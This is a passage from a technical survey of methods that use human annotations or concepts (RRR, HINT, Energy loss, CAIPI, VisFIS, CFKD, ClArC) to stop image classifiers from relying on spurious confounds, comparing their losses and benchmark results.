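Reports differ on how much RBR slows training. Shao and colleagues wrote that its extra computation hardly affected the total running time, which on Decoy MNIST was 9 minutes for RBR and 7 for RRR. On the same benchmark, Friedrich and colleagues measured 1,009 seconds for RBR, 492 for RRR and 96 for ordinary training, and they judged RBR infeasible for larger image collections. The conclusions differ partly because Shao and colleagues compared RBR with RRR, which is already several times slower than training without a penalty. The network matters too, since the one they timed had two hidden layers of just 10 and 5 units. Shao and colleagues also found that RBR needed fewer passes through the data than RRR, but Friedrich and colleagues timed every method over the same 50 passes, so their figures don't include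 that saving.

The later measurements are the better guide for networks of realistic size, especially because each value of λ tried requires another training run. For EfficientNet-B0, a network with 237 layers, Zhang and colleagues used 4 hours of graphics-card time to tune TAP, 50 to tune RRR and 140 to tune RBR. They did not have time to complete the remaining comparisons with RRR and RBR.

### Using attributions to choose a layer

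RRR-G fixes on the last convolutional layer, and TAP spreads its penalty over several. A recent method instead uses attributions to decide which layer to correct, and then changes that layer's weights directly, with no penalty. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, start from an image with a confound and a copy without it. They move from one image to the other in small steps and add up the gradients along the way, much as expected gradients do, to estimate how much a correction at each layer would reduce the difference between the two outputs. They then edit the weights W of the most promising layer:

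$$
W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k^*)^\top
$$

The vector k* holds the features that the layer receives from the image with the confound. The editing procedure solves for the vector Λ that makes these features produce the activations that the clean copy would produce. The matrix C summarises the features the layer usually receives, and its inverse limits the effect of the edit on everything else.

Earlier editing methods usually changed the last feature layer. Yang and colleagues found that in ResNet-18, a mid-sized convolutional network, the benefit varied widely between layers and that no single layer was always best. Their method can work with only one cleaned image, but someone still has to know what the confound is to remove it from that image.

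## Should the mask mark what to ignore or what to use?

The penalties described so far lower the attribution on regions that an annotator has marked as irrelevant. The alternative is to have the annotator mark the object and to reward the network for relying on it. Friedrich and colleagues class RRR, RRR-G, RBR and CDEP as penalty methods and HINT as a reward method.

The main argument for penalizing wrong reasons is that they are easier to name than right ones. It is easy to see that a source tag has nothing to do with horses, but much harder to say which parts of a horse a classifier should use. However, if one reason is penalized, the network can still adopt another wrong one. In the 5-by-5 images that Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez made, the only other rule was the intended one. In a real photograph, the next easiest rule may be another confound that nobody has marked.

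If the method rewards attribution on the object, the annotator marks only the object and doesn't need to know what the confounds are. But the network can still use the confounds, because it can combine evidence from several places. If it treats a person as evidence for a bicycle, raising the attribution on the bicycle doesn't necessarily lower it on the person. On Decoy Fashion-MNIST, a version of Decoy MNIST with clothes instead of digits, rewarding attribution with HINT left test accuracy at 58.2%, against 58.3% with no correction.

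The choice of what to annotate is separate from the choice of how the loss uses the annotation. A box around the object can also serve as a penalty mask if training treats everything outside it as irrelevant. *Where Not to Learn* (2026) does this by ranking image regions by importance and penalising a high-ranking region only if it falls outside the human box. This is stricter than marking a single confound because it also penalises the use of legitimate context, such as the road under a car.

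### HINT: rewarding the right order

In visual question answering, a network receives an image and a question and chooses an answer. If most bananas in the training data are yellow, the network can answer "What color are the bananas?" without using the image. The confound is then the wording of the question, so there is no region of the image to penalise. *Taking a HINT* (Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, 2019) therefore rewards the network for relying on the regions that people had used to answer.

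Their network didn't work on raw pixels. An object detector first proposed a set of regions, and the network received a list of numbers describing each one. HINT then trains it as follows:

1. Score each region by human importance. In an earlier experiment, people had sharpened parts of a blurred image until they could answer the question. HINT takes the average human attention inside the region, E_in, and outside it, E_out, and computes s = E_in / (E_in + E_out). A score of 0.5 means that the region got no more attention than the rest of the image.
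2. Score each region by network importance, α. This is the gradient of the correct answer's score with respect to the numbers describing the region, added up over those numbers.
3. Find every pair of regions that the two scores put in opposite orders. For each such pair, add the absolute difference between the two network scores to the loss.
4. Add the prediction loss, multiplied by 10, and update all the network's weights.

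HINT compares orders because the scores have different scales. The human score s lies between 0 and 1, while the network score α can be any number. Suppose three regions have human scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 and network scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1. Only the first two are in the wrong order, so the ranking loss is 0.3. If training changes the network scores to 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, the loss is zero, even though the least relevant region now has almost as much influence as the most relevant one.

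HINT's original results looked strong. It raised accuracy from 39.5% to 46.7% on VQA-CP, a benchmark whose most common answers differ between training and test, so that a network that has memorised them does badly. This used human attention maps for about 6% of the data. On the standard benchmark, where the common answers stay the same, accuracy rose from 62.9% to 63.4%. Selvaraju and colleagues also applied the ranking loss to the network's attention weights, which set how much of each region is passed on to later layers. Accuracy on VQA-CP was then 39.4%, no better than the baseline. They attribute this to the later layers, which can still disregard what the attention weights select, whereas a gradient depends on the whole network.

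A year later, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, showed that the gain did not come from the human maps. In their replication, HINT reached 48.2% on VQA-CP with the human scores, 48.0% with the scores inverted to rank irrelevant regions highest, and 48.1% with random scores, compared with a baseline of 40.1%. Accuracy on the training data fell by at least ten points in all three cases, which suggests that the extra loss simply made the network forget which answers were common. Adding a loss that trained the network to give every answer a score of zero on 1% of the data worked just as well (48.9%). The human maps did improve grounding somewhat, but only 30% of HINT's correct answers were influenced most by one of the three regions that people considered most relevant.

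The original figures are consistent with this. Most of HINT's gain was on yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 45% to 67%, while accuracy on questions about numbers fell slightly. HINT's results on VQA-CP are therefore poor evidence that rewarding the right regions removes a confound.

### Four losses and what each leaves free

Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, compared four explanation losses that use a box around the object. Let A_p be the attribution of pixel p for one class, and let the mask M_p be 1 inside the box and 0 outside. A⁺ keeps the positive attributions and sets the rest to zero. A hat means that the map has been divided by its largest absolute value. For an image of H by W pixels, the losses are:

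$$
\begin{aligned}
L_{1} &= \frac{1}{HW}\sum_p \left| M_p - \hat A_p^{+} \right| \\
L_{\text{PPCE}} &= -\frac{1}{\sum_p M_p}\sum_p M_p \log \hat A_p^{+} \\
L_{\text{RRR*}} &= \sum_p (1-M_p)\,\hat A_p^{2} \\
L_{\text{Energy}} &= -\,\frac{\sum_p M_p A_p^{+}}{\sum_p A_p^{+}}
\end{aligned}
$$

The L1 loss pushes every pixel in the box towards the maximum and every pixel outside towards zero. This is a problem because a box around a bicycle also contains a lot of background. Per-pixel cross-entropy (PPCE) raises attributions inside the box and ignores those outside. RRR*, which generalises RRR to any attribution method, penalises attributions outside the box and leaves those inside unconstrained. The Energy loss, which Rao and colleagues introduced, is minus the share of positive attribution that falls inside the box, so it doesn't constrain where in the box that attribution falls.

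An image of four pixels shows the differences. Suppose the class is "bicycle" and the box covers the first two pixels, a wheel with attribution 4 and some road with attribution 1. Outside the box are a person with attribution 2 and a tree with attribution −2, which counts against "bicycle". Dividing by 4 gives (1, 0.25, 0.5, −0.5), and the four losses are:

- L1: (0 + 0.75 + 0.5 + 0) / 4 = 0.313
- PPCE: −(log 1 + log 0.25) / 2 = 0.693
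- RRR*: 0.5² + (−0.5)² = 0.5
- Energy: −(4 + 1) / (4 + 1 + 2) = −0.714

The table compares this map with two possible changes to it. A lower loss is better in every column.

| Attribution map | L1 | PPCE | RRR* | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: (4, 1, 2, −2) | 0.313 | 0.693 | 0.5 | −0.714 |
| Nothing outside the box: (4, 1, 0, 0) | 0.188 | 0.693 | 0 | −1 |
| Box filled evenly: (4, 4, 2, −2) | 0.125 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.8 |

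The second map is the one in which the model no longer relies on the person, but only RRR* and Energy rank it best. PPCE gives a perfect score to the third map, in which the person matters as much as before. L1 also ranks the third map best, because the road's values were further from their target than the person's were.

RRR* is the only one of the four losses that takes the tree into account. The others discard negative attributions, so a map of (4, 1, 0, −4) would get a perfect Energy score of −1. The Energy loss can therefore miss a confound that counts against a class, as can a penalty on a Grad-CAM map.

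The Energy loss penalizes positive attribution outside the box and rewards it inside, because the two shares add up to one. For the same reason, a network cannot reduce the loss by shrinking all its attributions equally, whereas the original RRR penalty falls when all the gradients shrink.

### Which loss, attribution method and layer worked best

Rao and colleagues tested the losses on PASCAL VOC 2007 and MS COCO 2014, two collections of everyday photographs that often show several kinds of object at once. They used three versions of ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, each with its own attribution method. For the ordinary version, they multiplied each input value by its gradient. For the X-DNN version, they used integrated gradients, which work like expected gradients but with one fixed reference image. The third, a B-cos network, computes each output as a weighted sum of the input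 pixels, with weights that depend on the image. The terms of that sum form the attribution map, so the map describes the network's computation directly.

They measured classification by the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted objects that are actually present with the share of present objects that the network finds. They measured localisation by the EPG score, which is the share of positive attribution inside the box, and by IoU, which is the overlap between the box and the highlighted area divided by the total area the two cover. A stronger explanation loss often improves localisation but lowers F1, so they trained each combination with three penalty strengths and compared the best trade-offs.

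The Energy loss gave the best trade-off between EPG and F1 for all three networks on both collections, and L1 generally gave the best trade-off between IoU and F1. Both results are expected because the Energy loss is the negative of the EPG score, and L1, like IoU, rewards filling the box. A check using exact object outlines, available for some test images, was more informative. Within the boxes, the Energy loss put more of the attribution on the object itself than L1 did. It was also more robust to boxes that were too large.

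With the explanation loss on input-level attributions, the networks differed widely on PASCAL VOC:

| Network | EPG score | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| B-cos | 71.7% | 79.4% |
| X-DNN | 62.3% | 68.9% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 55.8% | 69.0% |

Applying the loss at the final convolutional layer improved localisation for all three. Rao and colleagues also found that applying the loss at a deeper layer could improve the detailed input-level maps of a B-cos network. At one intermediate layer, the gain was similar to that from applying it at the input, and training ran 1.7 times as fast.

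Better localisation usually came with a lower F1 score, though there were exceptions, such as an X-DNN that gained 7.2 points of EPG and 1.4 points of F1. The test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs, so these experiments provide little evidence about whether the losses remove a harmful confound.

### Waterbirds-100

To study that question, Rao and colleagues used Waterbirds-100, which contains composite images of birds on land or water backgrounds. In the training images, every landbird is on land and every waterbird is on water, so the background predicts the class perfectly. In the test images, each kind of bird is equally likely to appear on either background. They used boxes for only 1% of the training images and chose among training checkpoints using validation images with the same confound as the training set.

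The table gives test accuracy for the two groups that were missing from training and for all test images.

| Network and layer | Loss | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | All images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos | None | 37.2% | 43.4% | 68.7% |
| B-cos, input | L1 | 37.0% | 51.1% | 69.5% |
| B-cos, input | Energy | 40.4% | 56.1% | 71.2% |
| Ordinary | None | 39.6% | 53.7% | 70.8% |
| Ordinary, input | Energy | 42.4% | 47.9% | 71.2% |
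| Ordinary, final | L1 | 57.1% | 55.4% | 77.8% |
| Ordinary, final | Energy | 56.1% | 60.7% | 78.1% |

With the Energy loss, the B-cos network's accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 43.4% to 56.1%. Rao and colleagues highlight this result and call it "worst-group" accuracy, but the network did worse on landbirds on water, where accuracy rose only from 37.2% to 40.4%. Landbirds on water are therefore the worst group by the standard definition, which Surner, Khelil and Bothmann (2025) use in *Invariance Pair Guidance*.

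The ordinary network with the loss at its final layer did much better. Its worst-group accuracy rose from 39.6% to 56.1%, which is still only a little above the 50% expected from guessing between two classes. With the loss at the input, the same network got worse at recognising waterbirds on land. The B-cos network had the best input-level localisation on PASCAL VOC but did not benefit most here, so good localisation on ordinary photographs does not reliably predict how well a method removes a confound.

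Higher accuracy is possible on this benchmark. *AIM* (2025), which trains a network to mask its own features without human annotation, reports 89.1% accuracy over all images, against 71.2% for its baseline, though it uses a newer type of network.

Rao and colleagues also reversed the task, so that the networks had to identify the background and the mask covered the area outside the box. With the Energy loss, the B-cos network's accuracy rose from 80.1% to 83.6%.

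### Using a penalty and a reward together

*VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) combined a penalty on attributions outside the relevant regions with a reward for matching the human map. It added two objectives that used altered training images to teach the network to answer correctly from the relevant regions alone and to be unsure when it saw only the irrelevant ones. On computer-generated scenes, with questions whose common answers changed between training and test, accuracy was 36.8% with no correction, 38.9% with the penalty alone, 41.6% with the reward alone and 43.8% with all four objectives. Accuracy fell to 33.3% when random regions replaced the human ones, so this gain, unlike HINT's, depended on the annotation.

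Another way to combine the two is to extend PPCE with a matching term for pixels outside the box. *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared such a loss with others on photographs of 200 bird species, giving the inside and the outside of the box equal total weight. As in Rao and colleagues' work, the best loss depended on the measure. An energy loss put the largest share of attribution inside the box, 86.6% against 83.7% for the two-sided cross-entropy. The two-sided cross-entropy outlined the bird better, with a box-matching score of 76.9% against 65.1%, but classification accuracy fell from 74.9% to 73.7%. This dataset has no planted confound, so the comparison concerns only localisation.

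*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) is the most direct recent test, and its results are less encouraging. The researchers placed pictures of clothes on photographic backgrounds and added one of three confounds: a coloured patch, a background that matched the class, or a tint over the whole image. Their penalty acts on the share of attribution outside the object, much like the Energy loss, and their reward measures the similarity between the attribution map and the object's outline. On average, these two losses raised the share of attribution on the object by up to 14 percentage points, but raised accuracy on test images with random confounds by at most 1.6 points, even though the researchers chose the penalty strength that did best on those same test images.

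Dembinsky and colleagues also combined the penalty and the reward with the two image-altering objectives from VisFIS. This helped in some tests with a coloured patch, but it often did worse than the best single objective. They suggest the objectives interfere with one another. But they tuned each penalty strength separately, so a joint search might have found a better balance.

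## Can the mask be used without penalising attributions?

Most of the methods so far use the mask to evaluate an attribution map. The same mask can instead guide changes to the training images, so that the network has to answer correctly even when the marked region changes. This is useful mainly because a gradient penalty can miss a confound, as with the patch whose effect levelled off. A steep step is a more extreme case, because the gradient is close to zero both with and without the confound.

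Suppose a confound x is always 0 or 1 in the training data, and the network's logit is

$$
z = 8(s-0.5), \qquad s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-50(x-0.5)}}
$$

This function is a steep step that stays close to −4 until x reaches about 0.4, then climbs and is close to 4 from about 0.6 onwards. At both training values the gradient is about 6 × 10⁻⁹, so the RRR penalty is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷, which is negligible even with λ = 1000. Yet changing x from 0 to 1 moves the logit from −4 to 4 and the probability of "yes" from 0.018 to 0.982. Expected gradients would detect the step in principle, but 80% of the climb happens in less than a tenth of the path from 0 to 1, so most random samples would fall outside that stretch.

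Trained networks can behave similarly. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) applied RRR to a small network that classified points on a plane, with the vertical coordinate marked as irrelevant. The boundary between the classes was nearly vertical at the training points, where the penalty applies, but it curved elsewhere, so moving a point up or down could still change its class. Strong weight decay straightened the boundary. They also proved a related result for Gaussian processes, a statistical model of smooth functions. Even if the gradient is exactly zero at every training point, the output can vary with the marked feature unless the function is very smooth. However, smoothing affects the whole network, so it can also weaken the response to features that matter.

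### CAIPI: copying the example and changing the marked region

Teso and Kersting proposed explanatory interactive learning along with CAIPI, a method that uses LIME to explain predictions. When a person marks part of an example as irrelevant, CAIPI makes several copies of the example, changes the marked part in each, and keeps the original label. It then adds these counterexamples to the training set and retrains the model in the ordinary way.

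The two-feature model that illustrated RRR shows why this works. On the example (1, 1), the confounded weights (1, 3) and the correct weights (4, 0) had the same cross-entropy. On the counterexample (1, −1), still labelled "yes", the cross-entropy is 2.13 with weights (1, 3) and 0.018 with weights (4, 0), so adding it makes the prediction loss alone favour the correct weights. Counterexamples also expose the steep step, because a copy of a "yes" example with x changed from 1 to 0 has a cross-entropy of about 4.

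The marked part can be replaced with a random value, a chosen alternative, or the value from another example of the same class. Using a value from the same class is risky when the confound matches the class perfectly. In Decoy MNIST, for example, every training image of a 3 has a square of the same shade, so copying the shade from another 3 would change nothing.

CAIPI needs no derivatives, so it works with any model that can be retrained, but adding five copies of each image makes the training set six times as large. On Decoy Fashion-MNIST, Teso and Kersting measured a test accuracy of 48% without correction, 82% with one counterexample per image and 85% with RRR. With more counterexamples, CAIPI overtook RRR. Friedrich and colleagues found the two methods about equal with a convolutional network. Counterexamples gave 87.7% on the clothing images and 98.9% on the digits, while RRR gave 89.4%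 and 98.8%. In both studies, a program supplied complete corrections.

Counterexamples don't help every model. Teso and Kersting also tried them with support vector machines, which look for the widest gap between two classes, on the 5-by-5 images that either of two rules can classify. The counterexamples had little effect on a support vector machine with the usual penalty on squared weights, which could keep using both rules. One with a penalty that drives most weights to zero moved clearly towards the rule that the corrections favoured.

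CAIPI relies on being able to cut out and replace the confound without damaging the evidence for the class. This is easy when the confound is a grey square in a corner, but not when it is a tint over the whole image. The replacement should also look natural, because if it is random static, a network might learn to ignore static and still use the confound wherever it appears intact.

CAIPI's loop can also miss faults if it selects examples by uncertainty. Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020), in *Machine Guides, Human Supervises*, built artificial data with a rare class scattered over 25 clusters. The first 140 queries, chosen by uncertainty, came mostly from clusters the classifier already handled well and missed others entirely. The explanations shown with those queries would therefore have made the classifier look better than it was. In their alternative, the whole classifier is summarised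 as a list of simple rules, usually 5 to 30, and the person supplies examples that break one. This takes the person more effort, and the summary may be too rough to reveal a fault.

### Training against the worst change inside the mask

CAIPI tries only a few replacement values. Heo and colleagues instead ask for correct answers under any change inside the mask, up to a chosen size κ:

$$
\min_\theta \sum_n \Big[\, \ell\big(f_\theta(x_n), y_n\big) + \alpha \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty \le \kappa} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_n + \epsilon\odot m_n), y_n\big) \Big]
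$$

Here ℓ is the prediction loss, m is the mask, and ε is a change of at most κ to each input value. The second term is the loss under the most damaging change, and α sets its weight. The label stays the same because the marked region is supposed to be irrelevant.

Finding the worst change exactly is usually infeasible, so Heo and colleagues tested three approximations. Avg-Ex adds random noise to the marked region and averages the loss. PGD-Ex searches for a damaging change by taking seven gradient steps that increase the loss, but it may not find the worst one. IBP-Ex treats each marked value as an interval and computes bounds on each logit, layer by layer. It then trains the network using the lower bound for the right class and the upper bounds for the others. The resulting loss is guaranteed to be at least as high as the loss under the worst change, but the method scales poorly, and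 they recommend it only for small networks.

The extra term can fail if κ is too small. For the steep step at x = 1, κ = 0.3 covers values down to 0.7, where the logit is still almost 4, so the term would detect nothing. With κ = 1, the interval includes x = 0, and the lowest possible logit is −4.

Adding random noise to the marked region works badly when the region is large. Suppose each of D marked pixels equals the correct output, while one legitimate feature equals it plus noise of variance 1/K. Heo and colleagues showed that a linear model trained with Avg-Ex, using noise of variance 1, gives the legitimate feature a weight of K/(D + K). With K = 10, the legitimate feature gets 91% of the total weight if there is one marked pixel, but only 1% if there are 1,000. Independent noise largely cancels out when a model averages over many pixels, so their average still predicts the correct output.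 Replacing the pixels, as CAIPI does, avoids this problem because it removes the original values.

Their main comparison with RRR used three image datasets. The first was a harder version of Decoy MNIST, in which a coloured panel that revealed the digit filled half of each image. The second was the sugar beet leaves from Schramowski and colleagues, with a uniform background in the test images. The third was the ISIC skin photographs. The table gives worst-class accuracy for the digits and leaves, and worst-group accuracy for the skin photographs.

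| Training | Digits with panel | Leaves | Skin photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| RRR | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| Avg-Ex | 19.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% |
| PGD-Ex | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| IBP-Ex | 47.6% | 73.8% | 64.2% |
| PGD-Ex and RRR | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |
| IBP-Ex and RRR | 95.0% | 80.1% | 65.2% |

PGD-Ex and IBP-Ex clearly beat RRR on the leaves. Their lead on the skin photographs is less certain, because RRR's result there had a standard deviation of 7.4 points over three runs.

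The most striking improvement came on the digits, when Heo and colleagues combined either method with RRR. They traced it to the gradients. RRR had made the gradients inside the mask tiny but had also shrunk those outside, so the typical ratio of inside to outside was still 0.26. With IBP-Ex, the gradients inside the mask were much larger in absolute terms, but the ratio was only 0.05. RRR had thus weakened the network's response to the digit as well as the panel, while IBP-Ex had kept the response to the digit without fully removing the response to the panel.

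Robust training did not fully stop models from relying on the coloured patches in the skin photographs either. When Heo and colleagues painted over the patches in benign images, accuracy on those images fell from 99.0% to 62.2% with PGD-Ex and from 98.5% to 81.6% with IBP-Ex. The results varied widely between runs, but the average falls are large. The gradient search in PGD-Ex may have missed changes that remove a whole patch.

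They also tried PGD-Ex on six classes from Salient ImageNet, a collection of photographs with masks for irrelevant regions. RRR reduced ordinary accuracy from 96.4% to 88.3%, while PGD-Ex reduced it only to 93.8%. With noise in the irrelevant regions, accuracy was 82.2% for RRR and 90.2% for PGD-Ex. PGD-Ex has an advantage in the noise test because it trains on disturbances in those same regions, but that does not explain its higher ordinary accuracy.

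On the skin photographs, training with RRR took 2.3 times as long as ordinary training. IBP-Ex took 2.2 times as long and PGD-Ex took 4.9 times as long, rising to 7.0 times when RRR was added to PGD-Ex.

### VisFIS: showing the foreground alone

If the annotator has marked the object instead of the confound, training can remove everything else. The two image-altering objectives in VisFIS do this. Ying and colleagues call them sufficiency (answering correctly from the important regions alone) and uncertainty (being unsure without them):

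$$
L_{\text{suff}} = \text{CE}\big(f_\theta(x_e),\, y\big), \qquad L_{\text{unc}} = \text{KL}\big(U \,\Vert\, f_\theta(x_u)\big)
$$

The input x_e keeps only the regions that people marked as important, and x_u keeps only the rest. CE is cross-entropy, and KL measures how far the network's probabilities are from U, which gives every answer the same probability. As in HINT, a list of numbers described each region, and removing a region meant setting all its numbers to −1.

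Training on examples with the confound removed corrects a network less strongly than training on examples where the confound contradicts the label. The two-feature model with weights (4, 3) uses both features. Removing the confound gives the example (1, 0), on which the model's cross-entropy is only 0.018, compared with 0.313 on CAIPI's counterexample (1, −1). Training with the confound removed teaches the network that the object is enough for an answer, but the network can still use the confound when both are present.

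On computer-generated scenes, training with sufficiency alone made the network more confident when it was given only the irrelevant regions. Its average probability for the chosen answer rose from 55% to 81%. Training with uncertainty alone reduced that probability to 4%.

On questions whose common answers had changed, sufficiency alone raised accuracy from 36.8% to 40.9%, and uncertainty alone raised it to 38.3%. However, removing random regions, which requires no human annotation, raised it to 39.1%. More than half of the gain from sufficiency may therefore come from training on incomplete images rather than from human annotations of which regions matter.

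The closest comparison with RRR is an earlier method that Ying and colleagues retested, which also penalises squared input gradients in irrelevant regions. VisFIS with all its objectives, which include a penalty and a reward on attributions, did better in all three tests. It scored 43.8% against the earlier method's 37.5% on the same questions, and 34.9% against 32.0% and 31.2% against 28.7% on two collections of questions about real photographs. With a stronger pretrained network on the computer-generated scenes, its advantage over no correction shrank to about one percentage point.

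Sufficiency assumes that the confound is absent once the object is cut out from the rest of the image. Dembinsky and colleagues tested the separate objectives in 2026 and found that sufficiency helped most when the confound was a patch or background, and less when it was a tint that also covered the object.

### CFKD: generating the counterexample

A mask is of little use when the confound is a property of the object itself. Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*, encountered this problem in microscope images of rat ovaries. Their network had to distinguish primordial follicles from growing ones, which have more layers of granulosa cells around the egg. Attribution maps suggested that the network was not using these layers, but did not show what it used instead.

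They then generated counterfactuals, which are images altered to change a classifier's answer. To change the answer from "primordial" to "growing", the generator enlarged the follicle without adding cells. The confound was size, which occupies the same pixels as the real evidence.

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) uses such images to correct the classifier:

1. Choose a training image and a target class other than its own.
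2. Generate a similar image that the classifier assigns to the target class.
3. Show both images to a teacher, who judges whether the true class has changed.
4. If it has not, add the new image to the training set with the original label.
5. Retrain the classifier, and repeat with new images.

An enlarged primordial follicle therefore enters the training set as "primordial". It works like one of CAIPI's counterexamples, except that the classifier's own decision rule determines what changes, so no mask is needed. The 2023 version also added images whose true class had changed, labelled with the new class. The algorithm in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) keeps only the false flips.

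The second step needs a generative model, which has learned what realistic images look like, because following the classifier's gradient directly on the pixels tends to produce changes too small to see. In 2023 the search continued until the classifier was 80% confident of the target class, because an image right at the decision boundary would do little to move that boundary.

The teacher gives a yes-or-no judgement on each pair of images instead of supplying a mask. This takes knowledge of the subject, but the teacher doesn't have to locate the confound or know in advance what it is. For the follicles, a person judged 100 pairs in each of three rounds. Afterwards, the counterfactuals changed the granulosa cells rather than the follicles' size. A program can also group similar changes so that the teacher can reject a whole group at once.

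Most experiments replaced the person with an oracle, a second network trained on data without the artificial confound. This makes large tests possible, but anyone who had such data in practice would train on it directly. An existing mask of the real features can also act as the teacher, by rejecting an image if most of the change falls outside those features. In the 2025 experiments on simple squares, human, oracle and mask teachers all improved the classifier, while random judgements reduced its accuracy to chance. The gain therefore came from the judgements, not just from having more images.

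The teacher's judgements also help to decide when to stop. They are used to calculate feedback accuracy, the share of counterfactuals generated from validation images that the teacher accepts as real changes of class. In a test on faces with a brightness confound, Bender and colleagues found that feedback accuracy rose and fell with accuracy on unconfounded test images, whereas ordinary validation accuracy moved the opposite way.

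CFKD's main assumption is that a good image generator exists for the subject. On tissue images in the 2025 study, the newest counterfactual generator raised average accuracy over the groups from 55.3% to 78.7%, but three older ones did not improve it, and two of those made the classifier worse. A human teacher must also be able to see what changed in the image. In the faces with altered brightness, the change was not always obvious even to the researchers.

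Neither CFKD paper compares the method with RRR. The closest comparison is with RR-ClArC, which penalises sensitivity to the confound inside the network. Bender and colleagues report that CFKD did better than RR-ClArC on four of five datasets. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, also found CFKD the most consistently effective of the methods they compared, though both had worked on the 2025 paper.

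## What if the confound has no fixed place in the input?

Some confounds cover the whole image. A colour cast changes every pixel, and so does the stain a laboratory uses on its tissue samples. Others, such as follicle size in the CFKD experiments, have no separate region to mark. A mask for a colour cast would have to cover the whole image, so the penalty would also discourage the network from using the object. In *From Hope to Safety*, Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) brightened the hand X-rays of one age group and tried such a mask. RRR left accuracy on brightened images unchanged at 49.8%.

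The alternative is to describe the confound as a concept, such as brightness or size, and to correct how the network uses that concept.

### CDEP on coloured digits

Rieger and colleagues used CDEP to correct a colour confound without a mask. They gave each MNIST digit its own colour in the training images and inverted the colours in the test images. An uncorrected network got only 0.2% of the test images right, compared with 10% for guessing, because it relied on colour and the inverted colours matched the wrong digits.

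Because a single pixel has a colour but no shape, Rieger and colleagues set the target importance of single pixels to zero and left groups of pixels free, so that only interactions between pixels could contribute to the prediction. Penalising every pixel would have taken too much computation, so for each batch they sampled pixels from the places where digits usually appear. Their method raised accuracy to 31.0%, while RRR stayed at 0.2% and expected gradients reached 10.0%, the same as guessing. On Decoy MNIST, where the confound is a square in a corner, all three methods had scored at least 97%.

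The difference probably arises because an input gradient measures a pixel's effect in the presence of all the others. This mixes the effect of the pixel's colour with that of its part in the shape, so a penalty cannot easily reduce the effect of colour without also reducing that of shape. CDEP computes the pixel's score β from the pixel's own contribution and puts most of the effects that arise only in combination with other pixels into the remainder γ, which it does not penalise.

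Even so, 31.0% is far below what the same kind of network achieves on ordinary digits. The trick also works only for confounds visible in a single pixel, so it would not help with the size of a follicle, which depends on many pixels.

### Concept activation vectors

A more general approach is to look for the confound in the network's activations. Each layer represents the image as a list of numbers, which is a point in a high-dimensional space. If images with a colour cast tend to lie to one side of those without, the cast corresponds to a direction in that space.

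Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced this idea in 2018 as the concept activation vector (CAV). A user sorts images by whether they contain the concept, then trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups' activations. The CAV is the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. The dot product of the CAV and the gradient of a class score measures how the score changes as the concept gets stronger.

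A vector found this way can point in the wrong direction. Suppose a colour cast raises the second of two activations, while random noise raises or lowers both together. The best classifier subtracts the first activation from the second, because this cancels the noise, so its CAV is proportional to (−1, 1). But the cast itself moves images along (0, 1). Dreyer and colleagues avoid this problem by using a covariance instead of a classifier:

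$$
h = \sum_{x,t} \big(a(x)-\bar a\big)\big(t-\bar t\,\big)
$$

Here a(x) holds the activations for image x, t is 1 if the image contains the confound and 0 if not, and the bars mean averages. The result is proportional to the difference between the average activations for images with the confound and those without it. Averaging tends to cancel the noise.

To compare the two kinds of vector, they added known confounds to images and measured how VGG-16's activations changed. The average change had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the covariance vector, but below 0.6 with vectors from linear classifiers. Heatmaps of where each vector responded looked much the same for these confounds, so inspecting them would not have revealed the classifier vectors' error.

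The choice of images can also distort the vector. A confound is correlated with the label, so images with and without it usually differ in class too. *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2024) describes an example from Goyal and colleagues in which vertical lines are red and horizontal lines are green. Colour then appears to matter even if the network has learned to use only the lines' orientation.

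Delzer and Bender therefore compute the vector from images of a single class. This requires at least one class that includes images both with and without the confound, such as the benign skin photographs, only some of which have a coloured patch.

### A-ClArC, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC

Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) is a family of methods that use a CAV to correct a trained network. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, introduced the first two, which both shift an image's activations a along the CAV:

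$$
a' = a + \big[v\cdot(z-a)\big]\,v
$$

The vector v is the CAV scaled to length 1, and z is a reference point. The formula sets a's component along v equal to z's and leaves the components perpendicular to v unchanged.

Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) sets z to the average activations of images without the confound. This removes the confound's direction from every image and can work without retraining. Augmentative ClArC (A-ClArC) sets z to the average for images with the confound and applies the shift to randomly chosen images during further training. The confound then appears with every class, so it no longer predicts any of them, much as in CAIPI's counterexamples.

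Dreyer and colleagues added RR-ClArC, which leaves the activations alone and penalises the network's sensitivity to the confound:

$$
\lambda\,\Big(\nabla_a\big[m\cdot f(a)\big]\cdot v\Big)^2
$$

Here f(a) is the list of class scores that the later layers compute from a, and m holds one weight per class. This is the RRR penalty in latent space, the space of activations. RRR penalizes the part of the gradient inside the mask, while RR-ClArC penalizes the part along v. The layers up to a must stay fixed during this training, or the confound's direction could drift away from v.

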